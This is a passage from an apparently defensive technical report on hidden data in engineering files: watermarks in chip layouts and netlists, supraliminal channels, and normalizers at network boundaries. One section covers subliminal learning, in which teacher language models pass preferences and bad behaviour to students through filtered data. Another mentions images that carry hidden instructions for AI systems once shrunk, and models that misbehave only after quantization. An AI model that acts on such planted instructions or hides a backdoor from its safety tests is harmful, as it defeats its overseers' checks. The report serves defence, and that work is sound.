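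Kahng and Liu marked three features at once: the left-to-right order of neighbouring cells, whether a clock buffer serves an odd or even number of registers, and how often chosen connections run against the preferred direction of a metal layer. Between 97 and 100 percent of the placement marks, and all the clock marks, were still readable at the end of the same design flow. On the older of two chip technologies, wire length and total power changed by less than 1 percent, and the worst timing margin changed by at most 0.03 nanoseconds.

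These survival figures cover only the later steps of a flow built to preserve the marks. The table shows what happened when researchers deliberately changed the layouts.

| Mark | Conversion tested | Share of the mark left | Wire length after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even rows (1998) | Swap nearby cells | 95% and 84% | 27% and 42% longer |
| Small shifts of scattered cells | Another round of detailed placement | Under 90% | At most 0.5% longer |
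| Cells kept in one region (Zhang and colleagues) | Another round of detailed placement | Over 90% | At most 0.5% longer |
| Cell order and clock buffers (Kahng and Liu) | Change 20–70% of the places that could carry a mark | Under 75% for at least one type of mark | About 1% to over 10% longer |
| Wire direction (Kahng and Liu) | Reroute only the marked connections | Still detectable | Not reported |

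Detailed placement makes small improvements to a finished arrangement, so it changes a cell's exact position but usually leaves the cell in the same region. *Automated Physical Design Watermarking Leveraging Graph Neural Networks* (2024), which studies marks that a design's owner wants to preserve, reports that 100 percent of its region-based mark was still readable after another round of detailed placement. Local rerouting also fails to remove marks, because the wires around the marked connections stay in place and limit where the new ones can go.

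Zhang and colleagues considered their region marks robust, but Kahng and Liu later trained a program to find the marks and erased about 97 percent of them by disturbing a tenth of the candidate cells. The program learned from examples labelled as marked or unmarked, which a real attacker wouldn't have. An operator who places every cell from scratch doesn't need to find the marked region.

The 75 percent threshold is also too generous for a covert payload. Kahng and Liu chose it for proving ownership, and random guessing would match 50 percent. One of their designs had 170 marked groups of cells, which could still carry about 32 bits at 75 percent correct if each group held one bit and the errors were independent.

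Changing every group would be no better if each change reversed a pair of cells, because the recipient could flip every bit back. The program has to put each group in a standard order instead, which would probably lengthen the wires about as much as the changes in the test did. A new placement avoids this compromise because it optimizes all the cells together. None of these tests measured a complete new placement and routing, which Kahng and Liu explicitly exclude from what their marks are meant to survive.

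Renaming is also worth testing. Kahng and Liu's verifier finds marked cells, clock buffers and connections by name, and counts a missing cell or buffer as a failure. Their attacks changed positions and wiring but kept the names. New names would make the verifier fail as published, although someone with the original netlist could probably match many of the renamed cells by their connections.

### Watermarks in hardware descriptions

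Marks in a hardware description must survive synthesis to reach the netlist. In *RTLMarker*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether marks survive in Verilog written by three language models. Their system marks a file by applying some of 15 harmless rewrites, such as renaming variables, changing state codes or number bases, reordering conditions, and adding redundant logic.

In the source files, their detector recognised 88 to 93 percent of the marked designs. After synthesis, they found the mark in only 53 to 57 percent of the designs from one set of tasks and 19 to 26 percent from another set with many simpler circuits. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review of the field, says that these signatures survive synthesis, but they did so in only about half the designs at best. Wang and colleagues give no figures for area, delay or power.

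Synthesis removes comments, formatting and number bases because a netlist doesn't store them. Renaming variables in the source removes much less. When Wang and colleagues renamed every variable, their detector still recognised 83 percent of marked designs in the first set and 71 percent in the second. The other rewrites used to mark the designs remained, so a company that shares source code has to standardize much more than names.

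The marks that survived synthesis relied on extra logic. In Wang and colleagues' example, the circuit has an extra input called `watermark_trigger`. The circuit works normally when this input is 0, but its output depends on a hidden 8-bit constant when it is 1. Synthesis keeps the constant because nothing in the file guarantees that the input will stay at 0. An equivalence checker would reject a new circuit that lacked the constant, since the two circuits would differ when the input was 1.

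If an input isn't in the chip's specification, the normalizer can fix it at 0. Synthesis then removes the constant and the extra branch, which can no longer act. The checker must also fix that input at 0 when it compares the two circuits.

### Don't-care conditions

Strict equivalence preserves every output for every input, including inputs that never occur in use. For example, a chip that drives a numeric display might turn a four-bit code into signals for the seven bars of a digit. Four bits allow 16 codes, but only ten represent digits. The outputs for the other six codes can hold 6 × 7 = 42 bits, so seven such circuits could carry a 256-bit key through a perfect equivalence check.

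Engineers call these unused cases don't-care conditions. If the specification excludes the six codes, a synthesis tool can choose any outputs for them, and it usually picks the ones that need the fewest gates. This removes the sender's 42 bits if the tool's choice doesn't depend on the sender's gates. A fixed rule, such as switching off all seven bars for an invalid code, is easier to check but may need a few more gates.

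Other don't-care conditions follow from the circuit itself, so a tool can use them without consulting the specification. For example, the two inputs of the adder's last gate are never both 1. A tool can also ignore a signal whenever later gates block it from reaching an output.

A normalizer must not treat a circuit's unused codes as impossible unless a specification that the sender doesn't control permits it. Suppose a controller encodes five states in three bits, leaving three of the eight codes unused. Its designer may have made the unused codes lead back to a safe starting state, in case radiation or a voltage dip flips a bit. If the normalizer treats those codes as impossible, it may delete this recovery logic, and a single flipped bit could then leave the controller stuck.

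Memory contents can hide larger payloads. A read-only memory with 4,096 words of 32 bits holds 16 kilobytes, and an equivalent circuit has to return every word unchanged. If the chip's program uses only 3,000 words, the other 1,096 can hold about 4.4 kilobytes of hidden data. The normalizer can fill those words with zeros if the specification rules out reading them. It can't change the program words in use, and it can change constants such as filter coefficients only by rounding them within a limit that an engineer has approved.

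### Extra logic that has to stay

Some redundant logic serves a purpose that an equivalence check can't detect. Designers of spacecraft electronics often build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote, so that one faulty copy can't change the result. The copies all do the same thing when none is faulty, so a synthesis tool may merge them into one. The equivalence check will still pass, even though the protection is gone.

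Optimization can also remove gates that prevent brief false signals, buffers that delay a signal on purpose, and circuits that disguise power use to protect a secret key, so an engineer has to list the parts the tools must not change. Many design files can carry such instructions, but, as with tolerances, the normalizer shouldn't rely on the sender's.

Deliberate extra logic can also be hostile. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a design, often triggered by a rare signal. If the Trojan can change an output, a strictly equivalent netlist preserves it as part of the function. *Design for Assurance* (2023) notes that synthesis removes some Trojans with unconnected outputs. *SENTAUR* (2024) cites a test in which AES-T800, a standard example of a Trojan in an encryption circuit, failed to meet the conditions of correctness and persistence after synthesis.

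*Design for Assurance* also describes a targeted rewrite of a small part of a netlist for a reprogrammable chip. In simulation before the rewrite, an event activated the Trojan, which leaked the secret key. After the rewrite, the same event left the Trojan inactive, and the encrypted output was unchanged. The method has to find the suspicious logic first, and it may miss a Trojan activated by several separate signals in different parts of the chip.

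## Payloads carried by the design itself, and payloads that conversion sets off

A normalizer has to keep whatever a file's users need, such as a circuit's function or a bracket's shape. If the sender has any choice about that content, the choice can carry a message, which the normalizer will preserve along with the design. This limit applies to every format because it comes from the file's purpose, not its encoding.

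### Supraliminal channels

*On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden* (Craver, 1998) calls this kind of channel supraliminal. The warden can see the information in it but can't change it, whereas a subliminal channel puts information where the warden won't notice it. *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state* (Craver, Li and Yu) gives the subject of a picture as an example. A photograph of a sailing boat still shows a sailing boat even with a lot of noise added.

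Suppose the designer of a bracket can choose a wall thickness from 3.0 to 3.9 mm in steps of 0.1 mm, a hole spacing from 40 to 49 mm in steps of 1 mm, and a corner radius from 1 to 10 mm in steps of 1 mm. If every combination is strong enough and fits, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 acceptable designs, and the choice among them can carry about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000).

These 10 bits survive sorting the file, rounding its dimensions to 0.01 mm and even rebuilding the part from those dimensions, because the permitted values are at least 0.1 mm apart. The warden can read every dimension but can't tell whether the designer chose 3.4 mm for stiffness or as part of a message.

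Crawford and Aycock (2009), in *Supraliminal Audio Steganography*, describe such channels as often too slow for much more than exchanging keys. Ten bits per bracket is that slow. But Craver and colleagues sent hundreds of bits per second through a video chat program by encoding data in the visible positions of raindrops in its animated backdrops. The rate depends on how much arbitrary content the sender produces. An engineer might finish a few brackets in a week, while a program that generates designs could produce thousands.

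### Short messages and long ones

At 10 bits each, 26 brackets can carry a 256-bit encryption key, while the archive hidden in the statue would need about 28,900. The 26 brackets could all belong to one machine and arrive in a single assembly file, so a defender has to count design choices and revisions of the same bracket as well as files. A yes-or-no signal, such as an instruction to malware already in place, needs only one bracket with two acceptable versions.

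Capacity figures can hide this difference. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes 1 unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as the message gets longer. The channel's capacity is therefore zero by the standard definition, even though a 4-bit message arrives without error after 15 units.

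Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which accounts for a message's length and how accurately it arrives. A later *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information leaks from systems that fail only if the leak continues at a high rate. A company that mainly wants to protect a large archive of designs has the second kind of system and can probably tolerate 10 bits per file. If a single leaked key would let an outsider sign the company's software, it has the first kind, and a low rate only makes the leak take longer.

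### A proof that hidden messages can survive a warden

Hidden messages can provably escape statistical tests. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn showed that a message can also survive an active warden of limited power while staying secret. They define the limit by which documents the warden may substitute for each original. For example, he might be allowed to change at most 1 percent of the bits, or to deliver any part that is within tolerance.

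Hopper, von Ahn and Langford worked out in the 2009 journal version how weak the warden has to be. Take any document y that he might deliver, and add up the probabilities of all the innocent originals that the rule allows him to turn into y. The largest such total, over all choices of y, is δ:

δ = max over y of Σ P(x), summed over every x that the warden may replace with y

If δ is 1, the warden can deliver the same document whatever arrives, so no hidden message gets through. Hidden communication is possible when δ is less than 1, but a scheme that has to work against every rule with a given δ can carry at most log₂(1/δ) bits per document. A scheme can provably come close to that limit.

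The table applies the formula to the 1,000 brackets, assuming that innocent designers would choose each one equally often. In the middle rows, the company divides the designs into groups and treats those in the same group as interchangeable.

| What the normalizer may deliver | δ | Bits per bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Only the design it received | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| Any design from the same group of 10 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
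| Any design from the same group of 100 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Any of the 1,000 designs | 1 | 0 |

The figure is even lower when most designers would make the same choice. If 90 percent would pick the same bracket, δ is at least 0.9 and the formula allows at most 0.15 bits, because a sender who often picked a different one would stand out.

Engineering files meet some of the theorem's assumptions better than others. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which does not depend on the file format. It also assumes that the sender and recipient know the warden's rule, which they can easily learn if the tolerance is on the drawing or the normalizer is a commercial product.

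The sender and receiver must also share a secret key, which an insider can arrange in advance. A warden who adds a few errors to a channel can usually stop two strangers from agreeing on a key over it, but he can rarely add any to a supraliminal channel, because errors there would change the design.

The theorem also assumes that the warden alters documents one at a time and never drops or reorders them. A real company is stronger than the warden in the proof because it can refuse a file.

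The hardest assumption to meet used to be that the sender can draw as many innocent documents as needed, each independent of the last. The robust scheme also requires that the recipient can reproduce the same draws. Hopper and colleagues called this supply of documents the weakest point of their constructions and warned that a human may not be able to provide independent draws. Few engineers could design the same bracket a hundred times without being influenced by their earlier attempts. A language model or generative design program can do so easily, and two people with the same copy and settings can often get the same output. AI-generated files therefore meet the theorem's assumptions better than files drawn by hand.

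Hopper and colleagues expected their general robust construction to be impractical, and presented it as proof that such schemes can exist. Their theorem guarantees that no feasible test can tell the sender's documents from innocent ones. A designer hiding a payload in a bracket may not need so strong a guarantee, because an inspector with only a few brackets from each designer has little data to test.

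### Regenerating a design from its requirements

The last row of the table suggests a defence. Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden who is allowed to replace every document with a fresh, independent one can destroy all hidden content. A company can do this by entering the bracket's requirements, such as the loads, bolt positions, available space and material, into its own design tool, which then produces a bracket without reading the sender's file.

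This removes the sender's 10 bits only if someone else wrote the requirements. If the sender wrote five of them and could plausibly have set each to any of four values, the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations can carry the same 10 bits. The circuit's don't-care outputs were a small case of the same problem, since whoever chooses the values a specification leaves open can use those choices to send data.

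The tool also has to be independent of the sender. If it improves the sender's bracket step by step, the result will probably keep some of the original choices. If the AI model that wrote the first design also writes the second, the untrusted author is still making the choices. If the sender can choose among eight regenerated brackets, that choice can carry 3 bits.

Regeneration can lose design choices that the written requirements don't mention. The original designer may have left room for a spanner, or avoided a thickness that would vibrate at the motor's usual speed, without recording either reason. The company also has to repeat any strength or fatigue tests, since their results applied to the old shape. This may take an afternoon for a simple bracket, but with a turbine blade or a carefully tuned chip layout, the company could lose most of the work it paid for.

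An easier option is to restrict the dimensions a designer can choose. Suppose company rules permit only 3.0 or 3.5 mm walls, 40 or 45 mm hole spacings, and corner radii of 2, 5 or 10 mm. Each bracket then has 12 possible designs and can carry 3.6 bits, so a 256-bit key takes 72 brackets instead of 26. A designer who wanted a 3.2 mm wall has to use 3.5 mm, which is 9 percent heavier, or 3.0 mm, which is about 18 percent less stiff in bending.

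If a supplier can send only five brackets a month at 10 bits each, a 256-bit key takes six months to send. This limit on the number of files leaves each design unchanged, but engineers who have used up their allowance may leave a known flaw in place until the next month. A limit on file size is less disruptive and stops large archives, but it does almost nothing to stop keys, because even the smallest complete bracket file contains the three dimensions that carry the 10 bits.

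Despite these limits, a sender can still signal one bit if they have any choice left, even if it is only whether to send a file.

### Traits that pass between language models

In all of these channels, someone chooses the message. Language models can also pass on traits through their output without anyone writing a message, which is called subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

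Researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any reference to this preference from the lists, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the filtered lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the result: the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to behave badly passed on their bad behaviour too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

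Skills can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent at letter counting.

The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved. If teacher and student started with the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The student copies the love of owls as part of becoming more like the teacher in general, without decoding anything.

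The link between owls and particular numbers is probably arbitrary. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. The effect became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. Noise should have weakened the effect if the link depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives.

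A choice among ten animals takes only 3.3 bits to encode, and a typical training set of 10,000 lists, each with up to ten numbers from 0 to 999, has room for about a million bits.

### When the transfer works

A shared starting point matters a great deal, but recent work shows it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured the rise in preference in those cases.

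| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed it in Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma but found almost none in Mistral's Ministral. In one extreme case, Qwen students trained on number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the controls.

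Small changes in the setup can switch the effect off. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in about 13 percent with no system prompt, not far above the 9 percent before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA adapter). Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all weights trained, though in a much smaller model, so the adapter isn't always necessary.

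All of this matters only if the recipient trains a model on the files, not if they just open them in a CAD program. A company that trains a design assistant on tables or netlists written by another model could be exposed, although these experiments used number lists, text, code and chess moves, not engineering files.

### What rewriting does to the signal

Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the numbers in each answer destroyed the signal in the original experiments. Like shuffling, sorting a list during normalization removes its original order but keeps the same numbers. This may leave some of the signal intact, because Tang and colleagues found that the numbers' frequencies can be enough to carry it. They replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained,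 and in OLMo models, 5 to 36 percent remained.

Using fewer digits didn't reduce the transfer either. Van der Weijden and colleagues had teachers produce one-digit or two-digit numbers instead of three-digit ones. A one-digit number can carry 3.3 bits instead of 10, so the researchers expected a weaker effect, but it grew stronger for nearly every animal. The result shows that bit count is a poor guide to how strongly a trait will transfer. It doesn't show what rounding would do, because the teachers wrote short numbers from the start.

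The evidence on paraphrasing is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe cite an earlier finding that paraphrasing destroys the signal. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, reworded the questions in a set of worked mathematics problems, and student models still acquired the teacher's trait in many tests.

The choice of paraphrasing model also matters. Gisler and colleagues told a model to love dolphins and had it reword ordinary sentences, such as ones about microscopes or software updates. A second model discarded any version that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than those trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The rise was 11 points for eagles and too small to be statistically significant for owls. Even sentences that insulted dolphins raised the preference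 for them by 18 points when the dolphin-loving model had reworded them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated transfer through paraphrases in a different model, using a preference for tigers.

A company that uses a language model to rewrite documents may therefore add that model's traits to clean text, which a fixed program that sorts and rounds cannot do. If the rewriting needs a language model, the company should choose one unrelated to the model it plans to train, since traits usually transfer much more weakly between unrelated models.

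Changes to the training have worked better than changes to the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which most of the transfer disappeared when the student ignored the few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Finding these positions requires some idea of which traits to compare. Yanagisawa and colleagues instead penalised the student for moving away from its original behaviour early in training. This cut the average rise in the trait from 3.0 points to 0.2 on number lists, and from 3.3 to 0.9 on mathematics problems. The students trained on mathematics problems still improved at mathematics by 22 points, compared with 23 without the penalty.

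Egan and colleagues looked for a trait that nobody had identified. They trained copies of one model on several different datasets from the same teacher and looked for the change that all the copies shared. When they exaggerated that change, they could see which animal the teacher preferred. They also suppressed the preference by removing the change, with almost no effect on the tasks.

### When conversion changes what a file does

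A conversion can also activate a payload that was harmless until then. Security researchers have made images that show one thing at full size and another after a program shrinks them. Many AI systems shrink images before processing them, so such a system could receive a written instruction that the person who approved the full-size image never saw.

Researchers have produced the same effect in neural networks. A model can pass its safety tests at full precision and misbehave after someone quantizes it. A defender who quantizes models to remove hidden data could therefore set off the bad behaviour.

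Rounding can introduce a fault into an engineering file. Suppose a hole is 10.0049 mm in diameter and the pin that slides in it is 9.9951 mm, leaving a gap of about 0.01 mm. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 mm makes both diameters 10.00 mm, and the pin no longer slides, although neither diameter has changed by more than 0.005 mm. This could easily happen by accident, but an author who knows the rounding step could also choose the numbers deliberately. The digital filter that became unstable when rounding changed one coefficient by a millionth could likewise be the result of accident or sabotage.

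Inspection and testing therefore have to use the converted file. If a company tests the original and then converts it, it has tested a file that nobody will use. An engineer should check the pin's fit after rounding. A neural network's safety tests should run on the quantized version and be repeated if the company later switches to a different precision. Once the converted file has passed, the recipient should get exactly those bytes.

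The recipient's software may convert the file again, for example by shrinking an image or slicing a mesh. The company can reproduce that step and check the result if it knows which program and settings the recipient uses. It can also run its own normalizer twice to see whether the second pass changes the file. Rounding to 0.01 mm changes nothing the second time, so a second pass can't set off a payload. Shrinking an image by half changes it on every pass, so a reviewer who approves the half-size version hasn't seen what appears in the quarter-size version.

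## Running the conversion at an organisation's boundary

A company can run these conversions where files enter or leave its network. Governments already do something similar between secret and public networks, using equipment called a cross-domain solution. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) revised its advice on these systems in May 2026. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes a cross-domain solution as a way of managing risk along the data's whole path, rather than as a single appliance. The guidance is for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from one.

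### One part file from arrival to release

Suppose a supplier sends a STEP file of a plate that measures 100 by 60 by 10 mm and has four 6 mm holes. The company could handle it in six steps:

1. **Isolate.** The file goes to a computer with no ordinary connection to the company's network. That computer checks any digital signature and records the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its bytes.
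2. **Transform.** A converter reads the plate's dimensions, rounds them and writes them in a much simpler format.
3. **Verify.** A small program on a second machine checks the simple file against strict rules.
4. **Rebuild.** A third program makes a new STEP file from the simple file alone.
5. **Compare.** A CAD program, again in isolation, measures the distance between the original and rebuilt surfaces.
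6. **Release.** If both checks pass, the engineers get the rebuilt file and the original stays in quarantine.

The simple file could look like this:

```
10000 6000 1000
1000 1000 600
1000 5000 600
9000 1000 600
9000 5000 600
```

All values are in hundredths of a millimetre. The first line gives the plate's length, width and thickness, and each other line gives a hole's position and diameter. The checker accepts only five lines of three whole numbers from 1 to 99,999, with one space between numbers and no leading zeros. It also confirms that the holes are sorted, lie inside the plate and don't overlap.

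These rules cap the hidden data at 249 bits, whatever the STEP file contained, because 15 numbers with 99,999 possible values each can't hold more. The cap applies even if an attacker controls the converter. If the comparison also requires every dimension to stay within ±0.05 mm of the original, the cap falls to about 50 bits.

A mesh needs a larger format, with a list of points and a list of triangles that refer to them by number. Bratus, in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, recommends declaring every relationship between data items, because some later program will act on any relationship that nobody checked. The checker must confirm that every triangle refers to points that exist. It should also reject points that no triangle uses, since their coordinates could hold arbitrary data.

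The comparison program has to open the sender's original, so it is exposed to the same danger as the converter. It should run in a disposable environment and output only an accept or reject decision. Engineers also need to know what the conversion changed, such as the rounding step or any lost annotations. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's brochure, lists this among the NCSC's older principles.

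### Why a second program checks the first

Programs that read complicated formats often have bugs, and an attacker can craft a file that exploits one to take control of the converter. Chromium's security guideline *The Rule Of 2* gives the example of a malicious PNG image. A process with few privileges converts the image to a simple format, and a process with more privileges reads only the result. If the attacker takes over the first process, the second is still plausibly safe because its parser is simple. If one program did both jobs, an attacker who controlled it could skip the check on the converted image.

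The NCSC built its older pattern for importing data on this separation. According to Tutin, writing for the vendor Glasswall, the pattern required hardware to verify every file that crossed a trust boundary. Everfox describes a product of this kind, in which one server extracts the information and writes it in a simple structure, a programmable chip verifies that structure, and another server builds the new file. The chip checks the structure in hardware logic, so it has no software bugs for an attacker to exploit.

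Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the new NCSC guidance describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones of different trust. The NCSC is phasing out the older import and export patterns and will replace them. A product that complies with the import pattern therefore follows advice that is being phased out, although the reason for separating the two jobs hasn't changed.

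The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) recommends much the same sequence of converting files to a standard format and then validating them against a schema, a formal description of what they may contain. It also states that a system handling complex data can only reduce the bandwidth of covert channels. The plate's remaining 50 bits are an example of this limit.

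New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, considers conversion to another format more secure than sanitisation, which removes the risky parts of a file and keeps the rest. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) adds that some formats, such as XML, won't benefit from conversion. That advice concerns malicious content, and an XML file still needs to be rewritten to guard against covert payloads.

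### Round, then sort, then renumber

The order of the converter's steps affects how much hidden data it removes. Suppose a file lists three holes with diameters of 4, 5 and 6 mm. Their depths are 10.001, 10.002 and 10.003 mm, and the sender chooses which hole gets which depth and the order in which the holes are listed. The converter rounds depths to 0.01 mm, sorts the holes by depth and then by diameter, and numbers them in that order.

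| Order of the steps | Possible files | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Round, sort, renumber | 1 | 0 |
| Sort, round, renumber | 6 | 2.6 |
| Round, renumber, sort | 6 | 2.6 |
| Renumber, sort, round | 36 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the program sorts the holes by digits that it then deletes, so the sender's choice survives in the order. In the third, it numbers the holes in the order they arrived before sorting them, and each hole keeps its number. In the last row, it has both faults. With 100 different holes, either fault alone could let 525 bits through, enough for two 256-bit keys.

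Running the normalizer again exposes these faults. In the second and third rows, a second pass removes the remaining bits. In the last row, it corrects the order of the holes but leaves 2.6 bits in their numbers, which a third pass removes. The operator should therefore repeat the conversion until a pass changes nothing, and reject files that still change after a set number of passes. If an ordinary file needs more than one pass, the steps are probably in the wrong order.

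A stable result doesn't prove that a file is clean, since a program that just copies its input also changes nothing on the second pass. Repeated passes can also damage a part. If each pass refits a surface to within 0.01 mm, five passes could move it by 0.05 mm, which may be the whole tolerance. The final comparison must therefore use the sender's original, not the output of the previous pass.

### When the converter itself is compromised

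Every file goes through the normalizer, which makes it an attractive target. An older edition of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists attackers who interfere with security functions during design, manufacture or delivery. A CAD program used for re-saving is a particular concern because it is large and can write the same design in many ways. A tampered copy could remove an engineer's name from an outgoing file, then encode the name in the order of the model's faces.

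A malicious converter could also take data from one customer's design and hide it in the next customer's file. Everfox's product can start a separate process for each item, which clears the memory and prevents one file from affecting another. This also helps against a malicious file that takes over the converter. However, a converter that was already malicious when the company installed it could still leak information about the current file.

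A canonical form allows a stronger remedy, a byte-for-byte check. A second converter, written by different people, processes the same file, and another program blocks the file if the two outputs differ. A single tampered converter then has no room for a payload, whereas a tolerance check leaves it 50 bits.

The two converters should share as little code as possible, because a bug in a common geometry kernel would affect both. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends a mix of platforms, operating systems and software components in larger systems. Smooks (2021), an open-source data-processing project, argues that people should be able to examine a verification engine's source code in detail. Even with separate code, both converters follow the same written rules, so neither will remove a free choice that the rules overlook.

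Two uncompromised converters can also produce different results. Suppose their kernels calculate dimensions that differ by 0.155 micrometres, the largest translation error that Bijnens reported for simple shapes. With a rounding step of 0.01 mm, about 1.6 percent of randomly spread dimensions would round differently, and a plate with 15 such dimensions would fail the comparison about one time in five. Real dimensions are mostly round numbers such as 60.00 mm, far from a rounding boundary, so most plates should pass. Free-form surfaces have larger errors and many more numbers, so they would probably fail nearly every time. For those, the company may have to use a tolerance check instead, which leaves more residual capacity.

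The system also needs to fail safely. The GCSB recommends limiting the resources used to unpack archives, blocking files that a filter can't inspect and raising an alert. It requires a trusted party other than the sender to review suspicious data before release, and recommends an exception process for blocked files that someone legitimately needs. If a bracket's file won't convert, the company can ask the supplier for a different export or rebuild the part from its drawing. Having an engineer look over the original file is a poor substitute, because people are unreliable at identifying hidden content without technical help, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

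Error logs need cleaning too, because an entry that quotes a file name or a faulty field carries the sender's text across the boundary. Everfox passes logs from the less trusted side through the same processing as other data.

### Normalizers that change their rules

Hiders can test their files against a fixed normalizer, so a defender might change the rules from time to time. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* measured how well this works on network traffic. A sender and a recipient could use 50 methods to hide data in packet headers, and each method had one matching rule that could block it. The pair also had a side link for reporting which test packets had arrived.

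With a fixed warden that had 95 percent of the rules switched on, a transfer of 400 covert packets took only about 1 percent longer, because the covert sender and receiver soon found an unblocked method and kept using it. A dynamic warden switched on a random 40 percent of the rules and picked a new set every two seconds. The transfer then took about 25 percent longer than with the fixed warden and needed up to 35 percent more packets in total.

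Chourib, Wendzel and Mazurczyk (2021), in *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels*, tested an adaptive warden, which activates rules in response to the traffic it receives. A covert transfer took 29 percent longer than with a dynamic warden, but the processor load nearly doubled. In a simulation over Wi-Fi with half the rules blocking traffic, sending 100 covert packets took 110 seconds with no warden, 141 with a fixed one, 216 with a dynamic one and 343 with an adaptive one.

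The hidden data still arrived in all of these tests, but the wardens slowed it down and forced the sender to generate more traffic, which gives other defences more chance to detect the transfer.

Varying which rules are applied makes much less sense for files than for network traffic. On a fast network, a warden may have time for only about 30 rules per packet, according to a rough calculation in the dynamic warden study. A company can take minutes to convert the design file for a bracket, so it can apply every rule every time. If it sorted the rows in only a random 40 percent of files, a sender who hid the same key in the row order of five files would have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one copy through. A second converter also couldn't reproduce the output unless both converters followed the same schedule of rules.

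The advice to watch for probes does apply here. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends monitoring the size, quantity and types of traffic and acting when they exceed set thresholds. If a supplier sends thirty slightly different versions of one bracket in a day, someone should ask why, though the supplier may have a good reason.

### Signatures, watermarks and audit records

Normalization also destroys marks and records that honest people rely on. For example, a digital signature on the original file no longer matches the converted one. The GCSB requires agencies that handle classified data to validate a signature before export. The company can then sign the converted file itself and keep a record linking its hash to the original's. But the recipient now has to trust the company's word that the converted plate is the one the supplier approved.

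A supplier can keep its signature valid by running the company's normalizer before signing. The company's own pass then leaves the file unchanged, provided that both use the same version and settings. The signature can also carry hidden data, because many signature schemes let the signer choose a random number. The company should therefore accept only schemes that allow one valid signature per file, or remove the signature after checking it.

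Dolgavin and colleagues propose verifying an ownership watermark, removing it and reapplying it after cleaning. This has a weakness, because the reapplied mark is still data from the sender. If the mark's registered format allows 256 bits of arbitrary content, the mark could be an encryption key.

A register of individual marks would reduce this risk. If the sender could plausibly use any of 1,000 registered marks, the choice would carry about 10 bits. But someone would have to control new entries, or an insider could register a key as a mark. If a mark depends on the file's coordinates, rounding will invalidate it, and the normalizer will need the owner's secret to make a new one. Anyone who broke into the normalizer could then put that owner's mark on any file.

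Leak-tracing marks make each recipient's copy slightly different, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. A normalizer makes the copies identical, so a company that uses such marks should add them to outgoing files last, after cleaning. Ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,000 recipients, but any recipient with a normalizer can erase the mark before leaking the file. A mark in a part's dimensions is harder to remove, but it uses up some of the part's tolerance.

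Names, dates and construction steps can carry payloads, so an audit history can't safely stay in the converted file. The company can keep the history with the quarantined original and limit who can open the original. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls for an audit trail of data channels, security decisions and configuration changes. Also recording the normalizer's version and settings would let someone repeat the conversion years later.

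### What product tests measure

Independent tests of commercial products mostly concern malware. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023) describes a test of how accurately OPSWAT's Deep CDR removed known and unknown threats that testers hid in files such as office documents, web pages and archives.

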